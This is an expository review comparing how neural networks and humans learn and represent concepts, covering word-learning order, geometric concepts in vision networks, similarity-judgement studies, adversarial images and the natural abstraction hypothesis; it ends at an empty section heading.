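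Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, tested this using a larger set of recordings from the same project. They first used each word's frequency, concreteness and word class to predict the age at which children learn it, then added the order in which their models had learned the words. They compared the two sets of predictions using AIC, a score that rewards accuracy and penalises extra predictors. Lower is better, and they counted only a drop of more than 2 as an improvement. Adding the models' order raised the score by 0.66, so it didn't help predict when children learn words.

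Feng and Frank also compared models with the vocabularies of 20 individual children. A model trained on a child's own surroundings was slightly better at distinguishing words that child could say from words they couldn't. Simple word counts gave a slightly larger advantage, and the model's advantage disappeared once Feng and Frank accounted for word frequency. The models were small, and the recordings covered only a fraction of what a child hears, so a better model might still add something beyond word frequency. Feng and Frank don't think GPT-2 is a good model of how children learn language.

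### Children speed up, but language models don't

Two learners could acquire words in the same order and still learn very differently. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, measured this change using repeated vocabulary checklists for 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. His model of a child's vocabulary can be written as:

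ln(odds of saying a word) = ability at 18 months + κ × ln(age / 18 months) − difficulty of the word

The odds are the chance that the child says the word divided by the chance that the child doesn't. If the exponent κ is 1, each month of experience adds the same amount to the odds. If κ is greater than 1, later months add more.

Suppose a child has a 10% chance of saying a certain word at 20 months. The chance at 24 months would be about 12% if κ = 1 and about 43% if κ = 10.6. Frank's estimates of κ for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3.

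He then trained GPT-2 models on 24 million words of conversation with children, roughly what a child hears by the age of three. For individual words, the corresponding exponent stayed close to 1, both when he followed a model through training and when he trained separate models on amounts of text from half a million words to the full 24 million. The second test matters because a model is trained on the same text many times, so its progress through training is a poor match for that of a child, who keeps hearing new sentences.

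Frank suggests two kinds of explanation for the acceleration. Children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, so an older child learns more from each sentence. Children also learn how to learn, for example by using the words they know to work out what a new one means. If brain growth accounts for most of the acceleration, a child of any given age might still learn by a method like the model's, but if learning to learn accounts for most of it, the methods differ. The data can't separate these explanations, because older children have both more mature brains and more knowledge.

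The comparison is also limited because parents report the words a child says, which the child must be able to pronounce as well as know, whereas the models only had to predict words. Larger language models can learn a new word from a few examples in a prompt, although Frank notes that they usually gain this ability only after training on far more language than any child hears. His results therefore show that children differ from models trained on a similar amount of language, but they don't show whether word learning would accelerate in some other network.

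### Geometry and number in vision networks

Image-recognition networks allow a comparison that doesn't depend on language. In 2006, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues published a test of 43 geometric and topological concepts, which they had given to the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with little or no formal schooling. In each question, five of six pictures share a property, such as containing a right angle, and the test-taker has to pick the one that lacks it. The pictures differ in irrelevant ways too. Guessing would be right one time in six.

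An ordinary image-recognition network can't follow instructions for this task, so Wang and Varma (2025), in *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts*, gave each network the six pictures one at a time and recorded the activity in its last hidden layer. They treated the picture whose activity was least similar, on average, to that of the other five as the network's choice.

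| Group or network | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Western adults | 85% |
| Mundurucu adults and children | 65% |
| DINOv2, a vision transformer | 49% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 47% |
| ResNet-18, a convolutional network | 40% |
| ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network | 38% |
| Western children aged 3 to 6 | 38% |
| ALIGN, trained on pictures with captions | 24% |
| Guessing | 17% |

The two transformers also did well and badly on the same kinds of concept as the young children. The 43 concepts fall into seven classes, and across these classes ViT's accuracy correlated with the children's at 0.93 and DINOv2's at 0.91. Both people and networks did best on Euclidean geometry, which includes straight lines and right angles, and had trouble with transformations such as rotation. These correlations are high but imprecise. With only seven classes, a correlation of 0.93 is compatible with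 a true value from about 0.6 to 0.99, and each concept had only one question.

A trained network that does badly on rotation hasn't necessarily learned it late, so its scores after training don't establish the order in which it learned. A second study, *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (Wang and Varma, 2026), followed ResNet-50 through 90 passes over its training photographs and compared it with 400 people aged 6 to 51, counting two passes as one year of life. Overall accuracy rose in both, with a correlation of 0.50 between the two curves. People improved in all seven classes, but the network improved in only four. It made almost no progress on transformations, symmetrical figures, or chiral figures, which differ from their mirror images as a left hand differs from a right.

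The correlation of 0.50 is weak evidence of developmental alignment. The rate of two passes per year comes from dividing 90 passes by 45 years and isn't based on how fast the network or people learn. Almost any two learners that improve quickly and then level off will have correlated curves, even if they learn concepts in different orders. The study also used a convolutional network because Wang and Varma couldn't find saved checkpoints for the transformers that had matched children better.

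The network's representation of number changed in a way that is easier to compare with children's. People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when their ratio is closer to 1, so comparing 8 and 9 takes longer than comparing 1 and 9. Children's judgements become more precise with age. Wang and Varma showed the network pictures containing one to nine objects and assumed that more similar activity would mean a slower comparison. In their illustrative results, the ratio between two numbers explained 14% of the variation in similarity after the first training pass and 90% after the last. The pattern was weaker when the objects varied a great deal in appearance. The network developed this representation while learning to label photographs, without being trained to count.

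### What the geometry results imply about innate knowledge

Psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke argue that people have core knowledge, meaning innate concepts supported by dedicated brain circuits, and that core knowledge includes some geometry. The Mundurucu results support the view that people don't need school to acquire such concepts. But the Mundurucu could have learned them from a lifetime of looking at the world.

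The networks help to test this second possibility, much as language models help to test whether grammar requires built-in rules. If a network becomes sensitive to right angles by learning to label photographs, that sensitivity doesn't require innate knowledge of them. A child could still be born with something that a network has to learn from more than a million labelled pictures. The networks also start with some built-in structure. A convolutional network is designed to apply the same small filters across the whole picture, so it detects a shape in much the same way wherever the shape appears.

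The network's failures are harder to interpret. Wang and Varma suggest that the concepts it didn't learn might be part of core knowledge or require lessons in mathematics. But children aged 3 to 6 did no better than chance on any of the eight transformation concepts, so transformations are poor candidates for core knowledge, which should be available from an early age.

The training method may also explain some of the failures. As is common, the training program flipped pictures from left to right at random without changing their labels. This rewards a network for treating a shape and its mirror image as the same, but the questions on chiral figures require telling them apart. Wang and Varma acknowledge that people use vision for more than labelling photographs, and that a network trained on a wider range of tasks might learn more of the concepts.

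### How the structure of the data can produce the order

Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as that between animals and plants, before finer ones, such as that between birds and fish. Many neural networks do the same. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) explains why this happens in the two-layer linear networks that Braun and colleagues also studied. In these networks, the input identifies an item, such as a canary, and the output lists its properties, such as being able to fly.

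The facts the network has to learn can be broken into modes, each of which links a set of items to a set of properties. One mode might separate animals, which can move, from plants, which have roots. Another might separate birds from fish. Each mode has a strength, s, called its singular value, which measures how much of the pattern in the data it accounts for. Broad distinctions tend to have larger singular values because they involve more items and properties.

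If the network starts with small random weights, the amount of a mode it has learned at time t is:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a₀ is the mode's strength in the network at the start of training, and τ sets the unit of time. The value of a(t) rises along an S-shaped curve from a₀ to s. Setting it equal to s/2 gives the time at which the network has learned half of the mode:

t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1)

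Suppose τ is 1 and two modes, with strengths 4 and 1, both start at 0.001. The stronger mode reaches the halfway point at ln(3,999)/8, or about 1.0, and the weaker mode at ln(999)/2, or about 3.5.

| Strength of mode | 5% learned | Half learned | 95% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

The network has almost finished learning the strong mode before it has made much progress on the weak one. Tests at intervals would show two separate stages, although the data and the learning rule stayed the same. The stages appear because each layer's weights change in proportion to the other layer's weights. Learning is slow while both are small, then speeds up as they grow, and it speeds up sooner for a stronger mode.

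This doesn't happen in every network that learns gradually. Saxe and colleagues show that in a network with one layer of weights, starting near zero, both modes would be half learned at about 0.7, whatever their strength. The order therefore depends on having more than one layer as well as on the data. Brains and modern networks both have many layers, so a broad-to-fine order could appear in both even if they learn by quite different rules.

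The theory also reproduces some childlike mistakes. Children sometimes believe things that nobody has taught them, such as that worms have bones. Similarly, when a two-layer network can distinguish animals from plants but not yet birds from fish, it begins to predict that a salmon can fly, because flying is more common among animals than plants. It drops the prediction when it learns the finer distinction. A one-layer network never makes this kind of mistake.

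Broad categories don't always come first. People usually learn the name "bird" more quickly than "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues show that a middle level can have the strongest modes if its categories are very different from one another. The same network would then learn that level first, so changing the data is enough to change the order.

A match in order may still be evidence for a modest claim, such as that children and networks both learn gradually, in several layers, from a world with the same structure. It is much weaker evidence that they use the same procedure. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) draws a similar conclusion about language. It reports research in which the features a model represented changed during training in roughly the order they appear in the developing brain, and suggests that the hierarchical structure of language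 may lead any learner to follow that order. Saxe and colleagues' equations don't prove this, because they describe simple networks learning facts about objects, and nobody has done the same calculation for features of language such as relative clauses.

### What a developmental claim needs

Comparing the order in which neural networks and children learn first requires giving them similar input. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026), models learned about verb meanings ahead of grammar, and this lead was largest for models trained on speech to children, smaller for those trained on adult conversation, and smallest for those trained on written text. A model trained on Wikipedia could therefore differ from a child because of what it read, even if it learned in the same way. It could also match a child only because its input was different from the child's.

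Researchers also need to control for frequency and difficulty, as Feng and Frank did for words. A model's learning order is interesting if it predicts something about children's order that simple properties of the words can't. A good control would be a model that learns from the same text in a way known to be unlike a child's, such as by counting short sequences of words. If the control's order matches children's as well as the neural network's does, the network's match is no reason to think that it learns as they do. Researchers should choose in advance what counts as having learned something, since the results for GPT-2 changed with the criterion.

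The mistakes learners make are more informative than the order in which they succeed. English-speaking children often say "went", then "goed" for a while, then "went" again. A network that made the same mistakes on the same verbs at the same stage would share more with children than one that only learned regular verbs before irregular ones. The mistakes would have to be specific, because the flying salmon example shows that even a very simple network can produce a general type of childlike error.

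The most demanding test is to change the learner's experience and see whether children and networks respond in the same way. Researchers can freely change what a network is trained on, but they can't remove all verbs, for example, from the language a child hears. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a match in a single model shows at most that such a match is possible. They recommend comparing models with different designs, training methods or missing components to find out which features the match depends on.

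Ordinary differences between children's lives provide some of the missing experiments. If children learning one language acquire certain verbs earlier than children learning another, models trained on transcripts from the two languages should show the same difference. Children adopted from abroad at age four start a new language with more mature brains than babies have, so studying them could help separate the effects of maturation from those of accumulated experience. If a network has matched only the usual order of learning, there is no particular reason to expect it to predict how these children differ from others.

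## Do neural networks and people share concepts?

Two learners can learn words in the same order and still mean different things by them. Whether they share a concept depends on what sharing one requires, and there are at least four possible answers. The concept of a bird illustrates them.

| What has to match | A test with birds |
|---|---|
| Sorting | Do both put robins and penguins together and leave out bats? |
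| Typical and borderline cases | Do both treat a robin as a better example than a penguin? |
| Inference | If robins can catch a disease, do both expect sparrows to be more at risk than bats? |
| Extension to new cases | Do both give the same verdict on a species neither has seen before? |

A network that passes one test of shared concepts may fail another. A program with a list of every known bird could sort those birds from other animals perfectly, but it couldn't use the list alone to judge that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, or to classify a newly discovered species. A network's agreement with people should again be compared with how well people agree with one another.

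### The odd-one-out task

Most of the evidence comes from judgements of similarity. In the triplet odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The task requires no names or rating scales, and the third object provides a context for comparing the other two. A dog and a salmon go together as animals when the third object is a sofa, but if it is a loaf of bread, the salmon might go with the bread as food.

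The standard set of pictures, called THINGS, covers 1,854 everyday objects, which form about 1.06 billion triplets. Researchers have collected human answers for 4.7 million of these, or 0.44%, and use a simple model to fill in the rest. The model gives each object a weight on several dozen dimensions. No weight is negative, and most are close to zero. The similarity s of two objects is the sum, across dimensions, of the product of their weights. The probability that a participant pairs objects i and j, leaving k as the odd one out, is:

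P(i and j together) = e^(s_ij) / (e^(s_ij) + e^(s_ik) + e^(s_jk))

Suppose the dog has a weight of 1.5 on an animal dimension, the bread has 1.5 on a food dimension, and the salmon has 1 on each. The salmon then has a similarity of 1.5 to both the dog and the bread, which have a similarity of 0 to each other. The model predicts that 45% of people will pick the dog, 45% the bread and 10% the salmon. If a sofa with no weight on either dimension replaces the bread, the model predicts that 69% will pick the sofa. Researchers search for the weights that best predict people's choices, then interpret each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it.

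In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same task to two early chat models. ChatGPT-3.5 received descriptions of the objects, while Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures. They collected 4.7 million choices from each model and fitted 66 dimensions to them, the same number as for people.

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
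|---|---|---|---|
| New choices the dimensions predicted | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling for those choices | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

The first two rows are weak evidence of shared concepts, because they compare each system's dimensions with its own choices. A system with strange concepts could do just as well if it applied them consistently. The third row is better evidence, because it shows that objects people put in the same category also ended up close together in the models' dimensions. Guessing an object's category would be right about 10% of the time.

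All three sets of dimensions included animals, food, electronics and transport. Only the human set had dimensions for particular colours, such as red and white, and for some shapes, such as tubes. The models had narrower categories, such as vegetables and headwear, though Du and colleagues note that people may have merged vegetables into a broader food dimension. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a related gap for about 4,442 words. Language models matched people best on features that have little to do with the senses or movement.

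A model's choices can also differ from its internal activity. For 48 of the objects, Du and colleagues measured similarity in the open model Qwen2-VL in two ways, from its odd-one-out choices and from the distances between its activations. The similarities based on choices correlated with people's at 0.70 and those based on activations at 0.42, but the two measures correlated with each other at only 0.38. The distances may be a poor guide to what the model uses when it chooses, or the model may have no single structure behind all its uses of a concept. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) draws the second conclusion after comparing results from tasks such as listing an object's features and judging triplets.

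### Same choices for different reasons

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the reasons behind odd-one-out choices. They used VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, and 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. For each of 20 million triplets, they took the pair with the most similar activity near the end of the network and counted the remaining picture as the odd one out. The network's choices yielded 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people. The similarity tables for the network and for people correlated at 0.55, which researchers using standard RSA would report as moderate agreement.

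Two raters then judged whether each dimension was mainly visual, such as "round" or "green", or mainly about meaning, such as "related to food". They didn't know which dimensions came from people. Most of the dimensions from people were about meaning, while the network's were much more often visual or mixed. Four other networks had the same bias, although it was weaker in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions.

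Even dimensions that seemed to match differed in content. The network's counterpart to the human "animal" dimension had low values for some pictures of animals and high values for some pictures of cages and mesh. Mahner and colleagues also removed dimensions one at a time to see which mattered most to each choice. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network picked the same object because of different dimensions.

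Someone asked to pick the odd one out from a banana, a lemon and a fire engine would probably pick the fire engine, because the other two are fruit. A system that responds only to colour would also pick it, because the other two are yellow. But given a banana, a strawberry and a yellow taxi, the person would pick the taxi and the system would pick the strawberry. Random triplets contain few such conflicts, so a system can agree with people on most of them and still have different concepts.

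The image classifier was more visual than people, whereas the chat models lacked some of people's visual dimensions. If networks arrived at human concepts as a matter of course, we wouldn't expect them to differ from people in opposite ways. A network's training data and goal probably explain much of the difference. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a vision model's size and architecture had almost no effect on its agreement with human similarity judgements, while its training data and goal had much larger effects.

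### Teaching networks how people group things

If the training goal is the problem, a different goal should help. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tested this in three steps:

1. They adjusted a large vision model to predict human odd-one-out choices on THINGS. This "teacher" got 61.7% right, and the noise ceiling was 66.7%.
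2. They used the teacher to label a very large number of new triplets of ordinary photographs.
3. They fine-tuned several other vision models to reproduce the teacher's labels, including how uncertain it was about each one.

They tested the models on new human judgements, sorted by how fine a distinction each triplet required.

| Type of triplet | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
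|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Subtle differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| The boundary between categories | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The worst model was barely better than guessing on broad distinctions, although it could tell many breeds of dog apart. One model represented pictures of lizards as similar to those of plants and fruit, probably because of their texture, colour or background. After fine-tuning, it represented them as similar to those of other animals. On broad distinctions, the fine-tuned models agreed with the majority answer more often than people agreed with one another, which can happen when a model's answers are close to the typical human answer.

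The models learned from human judgements, so these scores can't show that networks arrive at human concepts on their own. They suggest that networks don't do so for broad categories, which standard training had captured poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did only about as well as the better vision models had before fine-tuning, so more capable general models don't seem to have closed the gap.

More surprisingly, fine-tuning also helped with other tasks. It improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons where the models had to learn new classes from one labelled picture each, and by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of natural photographs that often mislead classifiers. The way people group objects therefore contains information that is useful for more than predicting people's judgments. This is some evidence that human categories aren't arbitrary. It also means that a network can do well on many ordinary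 tests without having learned those categories.

### Typical and borderline members

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people readily rank the members of a category, considering an orange a better example of a fruit than a squash. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg then showed that membership itself is a matter of degree. A bandaid, for example, only marginally counts as clothing. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, Soffer and colleagues turned these studies into a test with 1,049 items in 34 categories and ran it on more than 40 language models.

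One study used an algorithm to cluster items by each language model's internal representations, then compared the clusters with human categories. On its measure of agreement, 0 means chance and 1 means identical groupings. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and did as well as models 100 times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, which derive one fixed representation per word from the words around it, came close to the newer models. Agreement at this level therefore doesn't require much more than statistics about which words occur together.

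Shani and colleagues also tested whether the models captured typicality. They measured how close each item was to its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this closeness with people's ratings of how typical the item was. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models of the type used in chat systems. By this test, the models match people's categories much better than they match people's typicality ratings.

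However, the test may underestimate the models. It relies on distances between representations of single words, and Qwen2-VL's choices matched people much better than its distances did. A model might correctly judge that a robin is a typical bird even if its representation of "robin" is no closer to "bird" than its representation of "penguin" is. It would be fairer to ask the models to rate typicality, as Rosch asked people to do.

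Shani and colleagues also argue that language models compress information more aggressively than people, at the expense of meaning. They scored each way of grouping the items with this formula, where lower is better:

score = bits of information the groups carry about the items + β × average spread within groups

The models' clusters score better than human categories on this measure. But the clustering algorithm, k-means, minimises the spread within groups, so it directly optimises the score's second term. People don't form categories such as furniture to minimise that spread, and they also need categories to support predictions and explanations, which the score doesn't measure. The result is therefore weak evidence about how people and models differ.

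### New cases and more abstract tasks

The best way to find out which concept someone has learned is to see how they apply it to something new. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) taught invented categories, such as "modis", to 24 children aged five to seven and to an image network. Each category depended on an object's size, shape or surface pattern. Learners saw six pairs of objects, with labels for one, three or all six pairs, and then judged 12 new objects.

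When the pairs were easy to compare and only one had a label, the children scored 100% on categories based on shape and the network scored 53%. On categories based on size, the children scored 69% and the network 91%. The gap for size widened when irrelevant features also varied. Even with all six labels, the children scored 48%, about chance, while the network scored 100%. From the same examples, the children tended to extend a category by shape and the network by size.

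There were only about eight children in each condition, and the children and the network got slightly different information. For pairs without labels, the experimenter only told the children to look, but the network's training signal indicated whether the two objects belonged to the same category. This extra information could explain why the network did better overall in some conditions, but it doesn't easily explain why the network did so much worse than the children on shape.

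Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, compared more than 200 networks with macaques, American adults and children, and Tsimane people from the Bolivian Amazon. In each of three tasks, participants chose the picture that best matched a sample. The first task tested matching by appearance and category, the second by the regularity of shapes, and the third by the relations between things. In the third task, for example, a pair of identical circles might match a pair of identical stars, because the shapes within each pair are the same.

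As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' and monkeys' choices moved further from those of human adults. Yet representational similarity analysis (RSA) showed shared internal structure between the networks and every human group. Li and colleagues suggest that the strategies overlap and that the networks may resemble an earlier stage of development or evolution.

Neither suggestion follows from the results. A monkey and a network can fail the same task for different reasons. Two systems can also share structure but use different strategies, since RSA may miss the relation that decides the answer. The similarity could also be in a part of the network that has little influence on its output. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that some vision models trained on pictures and text match people best in their middle layers, well before the layer that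 produces the output.

### How little a high score requires

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, show that a very simple training goal can still produce a high similarity score. They took about 1.26 million photographs, normally sorted under 1,000 labels such as particular breeds of dog, and ran them through CLIP. They found the three directions in which CLIP's activity varied most and split the photographs in half along each one, which gave 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups. The first split roughly separated natural things from manufactured ones. They then trained a new network from random weights to name only the group, so each label carried at most 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 bits for 1,000 labels.

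The eight-group network matched human and macaque brain recordings at least as well as the same network trained on 1,000 labels. It matched human similarity judgements on THINGS better than every other model tested, including CLIP itself. Networks trained with coarse labels on only 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the full training set, still beat the 1,000-label network.

Only some sets of coarse labels worked. Networks trained on groups based on raw pixels, which mostly reflect brightness and colour, matched the brain recordings less well than an untrained network did. Eight hand-defined groups, based on whether things are natural, large and usually found outdoors, worked almost as well as CLIP's. The labels therefore have to reflect something meaningful, and CLIP's may carry over some of what it learned from captions written by people. But labels from DINOv3, a model trained without captions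 or categories, also beat the 1,000 labels on similarity judgements once there were at least eight groups.

This is partly because the score compares pairs of objects, and most pairs come from different categories. If 1,854 objects fall into ten equal categories, about 90% of pairs do. A network can then score well by separating animals, food and vehicles, even if it arranges the animals in a way no person would. Similarly, in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) found that they could reduce a network to fewer than ten dimensions with little effect on its similarity to brain data.

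A high overall score on THINGS is therefore good evidence that a network shares people's broadest categories, but weak evidence that it shares narrower concepts such as "dog" or "chair". The eight-group network may have learned finer distinctions than its labels required, but we can't tell from the overall score. Researchers could find out by scoring pairs within each category separately, as the test with three types of triplet does.

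### Tiny changes that flip the answer

All these tests use ordinary pictures and words. Adversarial images, such as the altered panda that a network labels a gibbon, test whether networks and people still agree when a picture has been changed to fool the network. To make one, an attacker calculates how each pixel value affects the network's answer, then shifts every value slightly in the direction that favours the wrong answer. Each shift is typically limited to 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range, which people hardly notice.

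Such small changes work because they add up. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose raising any one of them from its minimum to its maximum shifts the log-odds between "panda" and "gibbon" by just 0.001. Changing one number by about 3% of its range would barely affect the answer, but changing every number by that much in the direction that favours "gibbon" would shift the log-odds by about 4.7, enough to cut the network's confidence in "panda" from 95% to about 14%.

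Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to build a classifier that resists these attacks. They noticed that an attack often fools only the final layers of a network. In an example from Fort's *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby*, a picture of a dog is altered so that the classifier labels it a car, but the middle layers still show mostly dog-like activity. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier takes in each picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from many layers, using a rule that stops one extreme prediction from deciding the answer. An attacker then has to find a change that works at every resolution and depth.

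HyperAI's *Adversarial Attack On Cifar 100* lists the classifier as 47.85% accurate on a 100-category test under a standard set of attacks. The remaining errors also looked more meaningful to people. When an attack changed the classifier's answer, the changes to the picture tended to resemble the new category instead of random noise. We would expect this if the classifier's boundaries between categories were closer to people's.

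Later tests cast doubt on the classifier's robustness. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that attacks designed for this defence largely defeated it. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* replies that their code let some changes grow to 160 steps, which is 20 times the limit and about 63% of the brightness range. Anyone would notice changes that large. According to the reply, the classifier keeps "non-trivial robustness" within the proper limit, which is a much weaker claim than the original accuracy figure. Standard attacks alone can't establish how well such a defence works.

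Agreement on ordinary images leaves open whether a network and a person share a concept, because it tests the concept on only a few of the possible images. If they agree on 1,000 randomly chosen photographs of animals, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 0.3% of similar photographs. But if each number in a single photograph can go up or down by 8 steps, that photograph has 2^150,528 altered versions, and the 1,000 photographs almost certainly include none of them. The person and the network could draw the line between "panda" and "gibbon" in very different places and still agree on every ordinary photograph. The difference matters when someone, such as an attacker, searches for images on which they disagree.

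One reply is that people can be fooled too, as when someone walking at dusk mistakes a coil of rope for a snake. *MAME*, a study of which changes to pictures people can detect, cites evidence that attacks aimed at a network's high-level features can also change the category people see. Its own results suggest that people and networks differ more in early visual processing than in high-level features, which fits the earlier suggestion that part of the problem is eyesight. The comparison is also uneven, because an attacker can calculate exactly how each pixel affects a network but not a human brain. With the same access to a brain, an attacker might find faint patterns that make people see a gibbon.

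The reply is a good answer to the argument that a network can't have the concept of a panda because noise can fool it, since by that standard people might not have the concept either. But it gives little support to the claim that the two concepts are the same, because then the same changes would have to fool both. People still see a panda, however long they look, under most of the faint patterns that make an ordinary classifier label it a gibbon.

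## Do natural-abstraction arguments give a reason to expect shared concepts?

Comparing particular networks with people can't show what a very different network would learn. A more general argument is based on the structure of the world instead of the learner. If some ways of summarising the world are much more useful than others, many kinds of mind might learn them. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction, in this sense, is a summary that keeps the information needed for certain predictions and discards the rest.

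Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divided the hypothesis into three claims:

- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains everything about it that matters far away.
- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** many kinds of mind learn and use roughly the same summaries.

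An argument for shared concepts needs all three claims to be true. For example, if convergence were true but human-compatibility were false, different networks might learn the same concepts, but ones that no person has.

Temperature is the standard example. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and an exact description would need six numbers for each, three for its position and three for its velocity. But a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, are enough to predict how the air will affect a thermometer or a balloon. The other details soon stop being useful, even if they were measured very precisely, because collisions amplify tiny uncertainties. The molecules' total energy still matters because collisions don't change it. People have a concept of temperature, and the hypothesis predicts that other minds dealing with gases would develop one too.

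### What makes a summary natural

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a bent coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define a latent Λ as natural over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

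Mediation means once you know Λ, learning one part doesn't help you predict the other. Redundancy means you can work out Λ from either part alone, using some function f₁ or f₂.

Suppose the parts are two well-separated chunks of gas in a sealed container that has settled to an even temperature. You can measure the temperature in either chunk, and once you know it, examining the molecules in one chunk gives you almost no further information about those in the other. Temperature is therefore very nearly a natural latent. "Temperature plus the position of one molecule" fails redundancy, because you can't work out that position from the other chunk. "Above or below 50°C" fails mediation, because the exact temperature of one chunk would still help you predict the other.

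An earlier definition, in Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), required only that the latent be recoverable when any one part is missing. For example, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* notes that 999 rolls of a biased die reveal its bias about as well as 1,000 do. The 2025 definition is stricter because each part must be enough by itself to recover the latent, and a single roll reveals very little about the bias. The stricter definition is easier to satisfy if many small parts are grouped into a few large ones. With two parts, the definitions are nearly the same, because leaving one out leaves only the other.

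Suppose someone flips a bent coin 1,000 times, and the two parts are the first 500 flips and the last 500. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the share of heads in each half will typically be within about 2 percentage points of 70%, so either half is enough to estimate the bias. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second half from seeing the first. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent.

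The exact number of heads is a similar summary, but it doesn't qualify because knowing the total makes each half informative about the other. If there were 700 heads in total and 345 in the first half, there must have been 355 in the second. Which side the coin favours doesn't qualify either. Either half usually reveals it, but someone who knows it can still learn about one half from the other. If every bias was equally likely to begin with, someone who knows only that the coin favours heads should expect about 375 heads in the second half. After seeing 300 in the first half, they should expect about 300.

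The number of flips matters too. With only two flips, one in each part, a single head barely narrows down the bias, and no latent comes close to meeting both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell calculated how well one batch of 1,000 flips predicts which side came up more often in another batch. On average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty remained, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. Most of this uncertainty came from nearly fair coins.

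### What the translation theorem proves

Wentworth and Lorell use natural latents to ask when one mind's concepts can be translated into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents, each of which satisfies mediation. They prove that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

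Temperature shows why a natural latent is enough. Suppose Alice's latent is the temperature of a gas. Bob's latent satisfies mediation, so two chunks of the gas are independent once its value is held fixed. The temperatures worked out from each chunk must then be independent too. But they are always equal, and two quantities can be both independent and always equal only if neither varies. Each value of Bob's latent therefore fixes the temperature.

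Alice must be able to work out her latent from either chunk alone, which is the redundancy condition, because Bob could use the complete state of either chunk as his latent. Either choice satisfies mediation, since someone who already knows everything about one chunk can learn nothing more from it about the other. Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's in both cases.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about both parts, agree on how to divide the world into those parts, and have latents that account for everything the parts share. The result still holds when mediation and redundancy are slightly imperfect, but it can fail when the agents' predictions differ slightly. This is a serious limit because a person and a network will never predict everything identically.

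Even if all the assumptions hold, Bob may have no concept of temperature. If his latent is the complete state of one chunk, someone could calculate the temperature from it, but Bob might never do so. The theorem is therefore about whether two minds have the same information, which is a weaker claim than having the same concepts. If Bob's latent is also natural, each agent's latent can be worked out from the other's. Wentworth and Lorell expect minds with limited memory to favour natural latents, since these are the smallest summaries that satisfy mediation. That is plausible, but they present it only as an intuition.

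### The gap between the theorems and the hypothesis

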